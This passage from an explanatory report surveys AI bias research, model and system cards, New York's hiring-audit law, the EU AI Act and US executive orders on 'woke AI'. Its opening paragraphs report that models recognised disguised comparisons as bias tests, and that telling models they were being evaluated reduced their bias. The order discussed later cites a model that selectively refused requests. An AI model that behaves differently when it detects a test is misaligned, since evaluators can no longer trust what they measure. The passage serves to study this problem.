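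There are more innocent explanations. Equal shares are correct when needs are equal. Part of the $121 may also be noise, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so chance differences in opposite directions could not cancel out. In any case, race mattered much less than the reason for needing help. Claimants whose trouble came from outside causes received $469 more on average than those whose own choices caused it.

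Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank candidates who were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked them as tied every time, just as they did when only race differed, so the equal treatment was not specific to race. But when the researchers later asked what the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons were for, the models described them as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models were reacting to being tested or responding sensibly to identical applications.

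They also disguised some tests by varying the candidates' qualifications. When asked an open question about these, the models mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time, and there was still no clear racial gap. The hiring results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had found, but the lending and emergency care tests were too imprecise to do so. A candidate's place on the list mattered about as much as race, or more, with the first candidate gaining 0.11 places.

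Prompts that resemble a test can change a model's answers without the model detecting that it is being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that such prompts changed the gender bias it measured, but argued that the models might simply have learned different habits from the bias tests in their training text. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence that mentioning a test can change the result. It found that a sentence telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced bias, although it measured how far a model's own values slanted its answers, not racial bias.

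Even an undetected test may be a poor guide to real use. Gao and colleagues, and in most of their tests Vohra and Ravikiran, turned off the step-by-step reasoning that many current models can do before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning lowered scores for implicit bias, but left open whether it would also improve real decisions. An employer's own instructions could also increase or reduce bias. Prompt tests are good at showing that a name or dialect caused a difference, because the researcher changes nothing else. To measure the resulting harm, researchers would need records of real decisions, like the hospital records Obermeyer and colleagues used.

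### New subjects at the conferences

Language models also led the two conferences to take up subjects that have little to do with comparing groups. *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (Bozkurt, Sepúlveda Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes papers for sessions on data work, fact-checking and "pluralistic alignment", which means building AI for people who want different things. One of the papers found that most people don't want AI to influence them. At AIES that year, Lange's prizewinning paper was about what developers of AI assistants owe to users.

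Some of the research on labour examines unequal treatment of speakers of different languages. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues studied how six social media platforms divide human moderators among languages. Several official EU languages had no reported moderators on some platforms, and Arabic and Spanish had fewer than English relative to their use.

These subjects do not seem to have displaced work on race, at least up to 2025. Silva and Oduro found that the share of race-focused papers held steady through the years in which chatbots became common. FAccT's 2026 programme also included work on race, such as the dialect study by Kondapally and colleagues.

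## What did the agenda change in law and company practice?

Model cards are the clearest case of an idea moving from one of the two conferences into everyday use. A model card is a document that developers publish with an AI model to explain what it is for, how they tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), including Gebru and Raji, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at FAT* in January 2019. They cited *Gender Shades* as a case in which people discovered a product's errors only after it was in use.

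A card has nine sections. The table shows how Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for software that detects smiles in photos.

| Section | Smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Fun or assistive photo apps, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Gender and age, as annotators judged them from the photo |
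| Metrics | Four error rates, including false positives and false negatives |
| Evaluation data | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type |

The software's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combined groups as well as single ones. To explain why, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, even though all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory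 workers were men.

The last row shows how hard it was to carry out the idea. Mitchell and colleagues listed race and skin type as relevant to the smile detector, but no public set of smile photos had those labels. They pointed out that American regulators had required drug companies to report trial results by age, race and gender since 1998, but model cards were voluntary, and a card could be no more reliable than the people who wrote it.

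### What happened to results by group

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format and publishes guidelines for it. Mitchell now works there, which links the paper directly to the practice. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied all 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used software to search the 32,111 cards for each section.

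| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for everybody. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and weekly downloads of the models rose moderately afterwards, so a basic card takes little work and may attract users. Reporting results by race takes more work because someone has to find or build test data with racial labels.

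Large AI companies now publish "system cards" for their main models. Mitchell and colleagues had imagined one or two pages, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200. About three of them cover demographic bias, measured with BBQ, the set of stereotype questions described in the previous section. Mythos 5.1 was right on every question where the correct answer was that nobody could tell, and on 89.9% of those with enough information to answer. Its bias score on the second kind was −0.91%, where zero means that errors don't lean towards or away from stereotypes.

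These scores pool race with age, gender, disability and other traits. If a test had equal numbers of questions about race and age, and a model's errors leaned 3% towards stereotypes about race and 3% away from stereotypes about age, the pooled score would be zero. Readers of the card can't tell whether biases cancelled out in this way.

The bias section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card has no results on race. OpenAI ran conversations in which a user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. Another model rated the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reports one overall figure comparing the answers given to users with men's names and users with women's names.

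Two of the leading companies thus continued to publish a card but left out results for separate racial groups. Part of the reason may be technical, since a single error rate can summarize how well a smile detector works but not a chatbot with thousands of uses. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts that nobody can foresee all those uses, and recommends that companies gather information for others to act on later instead of guaranteeing fair outcomes in advance. But researchers have tested chatbots for racial bias in hiring and lending, so the companies could report such tests.

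*Position* (2026) describes the coverage of fairness in model cards as "encouraged but general" and proposes stricter "Fairness Cards". These would require developers to disclose which families of prompts they used, how much results varied across repeated tests, and how often the model refused to answer. This would make it harder to publish one lucky result, though Fairness Cards, like model cards, would be voluntary unless a law required them.

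### New York's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and put it into effect in 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for differences in results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

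If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths guideline in American employment practice, which Sweeney used to judge adverts. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

City rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race. Suppose a tool produces these results:

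| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 20 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| White applicants selected | 32 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| All applicants selected | 52 of 200 (26%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 108 of 400 (27%) |

The ratio is 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants and for women compared with men, but 0.63 for Black women compared with Black men or white women. General Motors' hiring had a similar pattern.

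A ratio of selection rates does not reflect the number of applicants, so it can mislead in small firms. If a firm selects 2 of 10 Black applicants and 3 of 10 white applicants, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more Black applicant would raise it to 1. If a firm selects 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 300 of 1,000 white applicants, the ratio is the same, but chance is a much less likely explanation.

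This measure predates the conferences. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978, forty years before FAT* first met. *Gender Shades* had made audits of combined groups familiar by the time the city acted, but the city could also have taken that idea from employment law. The conferences' contribution is easier to document afterwards, when their researchers studied how well the law worked.

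*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law as a case study and notes that it leaves much to auditors, including how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Auditors can also leave out data from certain periods, such as a bad year, if the published audit discloses the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on audits under the law to discuss further problems, including unreliable data and the choice of groups. They work for a company that sells audit software, so they had both practical experience of the law and a commercial interest in it.

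At FAccT 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues presented *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's Local Law 144 in which 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These counts can't be turned into a compliance rate, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The 373 employers with no posted audit may have broken the law, used no such software, or concluded that theirs fell outside the law's definition.

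Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may pass, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The public record could therefore consist mostly of software that looks fair, even though the law was meant to expose biased software.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, released an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one.

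DiNapoli said in a statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can't complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

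### The European Union's AI Act

New York's law requires tests of a tool's results, while the European Union's AI Act also regulates the data used to train and test it. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine this data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 10 does not set a four-fifths rule or prescribe either of the fairness measures that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over.

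European companies face a legal obstacle to checking for racial bias that American companies don't. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, so a company needs a specific legal ground to use it, even for an audit. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally gave developers of high-risk systems a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. Researchers had presented work on auditing without racial data at FAT* in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the Act, but the similarity doesn't show that lawmakers drew on that work.

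Amendments to the EU AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also delay the duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring and credit. The original date for these uses was August 2026. Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

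European companies have wider permission to look for racial bias more than a year before most of them are required to do so. Until that requirement applies, nobody can tell whether Article 10 of the EU AI Act has made high-risk systems fairer.

### The order against "woke AI"

The US federal government turned against part of this agenda. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, he described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a "destructive" ideology that replaces truth with preferred outcomes. He gave three examples, one of which matches Gemini's images of historical figures. The others were a model that celebrated the achievements of other races but refused to celebrate those of white people, and one that opposed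 "misgendering" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them. New contracts must include these terms, and a company that breaks them and fails to fix the problem must pay the cost of shutting down its system.

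Trump's order defines DEI to include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", all familiar ideas at FAccT. It covers only government purchases and does not forbid research on these ideas. The definition also includes racial discrimination, so swapping the names on job applications would be a sensible way to check whether a model complies. Most of the newer models Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black names, which would trouble Trump's supporters as much as a preference for white names troubles civil rights groups.

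Supporters argued that Trump's executive order would make AI more accurate. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, welcomed the end of government purchases of systems that depict George Washington as Black. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* predicted that opponents would call the ban censorship, but said the goal was AI "grounded in factual, unbiased data".

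Opponents rejected that description. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, said there was no such thing as woke AI, only technology that discriminates and technology that works for everyone. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order and warned that they would have a financial incentive to keep their chatbots from producing anything that upset the administration.

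The two sides have less to disagree about in the case of George Washington, because there is a right answer. Questions about systemic racism are harder. A truthful description of the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied has to include a large racial disparity that nobody is known to have intended, and many people would call that systemic racism. An official could judge that description accurate under the first principle and ideological under the second. Markey's concern is strongest here, because a company that wants a contract has a reason to avoid the subject.

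The order allowed companies to show neutrality by disclosing their instructions to a model or their test results, without revealing the model's inner workings. The guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to agencies in December 2025 relies heavily on documents from the seller, including model, system or data cards. Model cards, which Gebru and Raji helped design to expose racial and other biases, thus became one way for a company to show that its model is free of DEI.

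Companies now also use "bias" to mean political slant. Fox News reported that OpenAI had built an automated system to measure political bias and found much less of it in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 treated both sides with similar care in 98.3% of 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The card scores political balance separately but includes race in a pooled score. The order may have encouraged companies to measure slant, but they would have had reasons to do so anyway because they have customers of every political view.

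### Disparate impact, standards and state laws

An earlier order, from April 2025, may matter more for research on bias. Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal idea behind the four-fifths guideline. He argued that such rules push employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, which conflicts with treating people as individuals. Civil rights lawyers reply that without the rules, an employer could keep a useless test that excludes Black applicants unless someone could prove the exclusion was intentional. The order leaves New York's law in place, but fewer federal cases would give employers less reason to worry about a low ratio.

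The administration also wanted to change the language of technical standards. NIST, the agency that tested face recognition in 2019, publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The guide lists fairness, with "harmful bias managed", among the features of trustworthy AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the guide's references to DEI, misinformation and climate change. Companies and other governments use the guide, so new wording could affect what they test for.

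In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. As passed in 2024, that law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Trump argued that the law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid differences between groups. He also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

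Trump's argument fits some cases better than others. A law that required equal approval rates would have led the imaginary bank in the first section to make bad loans. But Microsoft's face software became fairer and more accurate at the same time, and the health algorithm was biased because it predicted cost instead of illness. Colorado's law required reasonable care, a much weaker standard than equal results.

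### Effects on researchers and the conferences

Grant cuts have had the most direct effect on researchers. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, announced that it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, such as those on DEI and misinformation. The NSF and Amazon had once jointly funded research on fairness in AI. In June a federal judge ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers while their lawsuit continued. The NSF's announcement included no figure for AI, so it doesn't show how much research on racial bias stopped.

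Effects on the conferences are harder to find. FAccT's 2026 submission deadline was the first after the July order, and submissions still rose. AIES stayed about the same size. These totals rule out a general collapse, but American researchers could have dropped studies of race while researchers elsewhere submitted more papers on other subjects. Silva and Oduro found that the share of papers focused on race held steady up to 2025, but researchers had submitted most of that year's papers before the July order.

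FAccT dropped the name "DEI Scholars" from its website menu in 2025, the year the Trump administration began its campaign against DEI. The organisers may have done this to protect American participants or sponsors, or for an unrelated reason.
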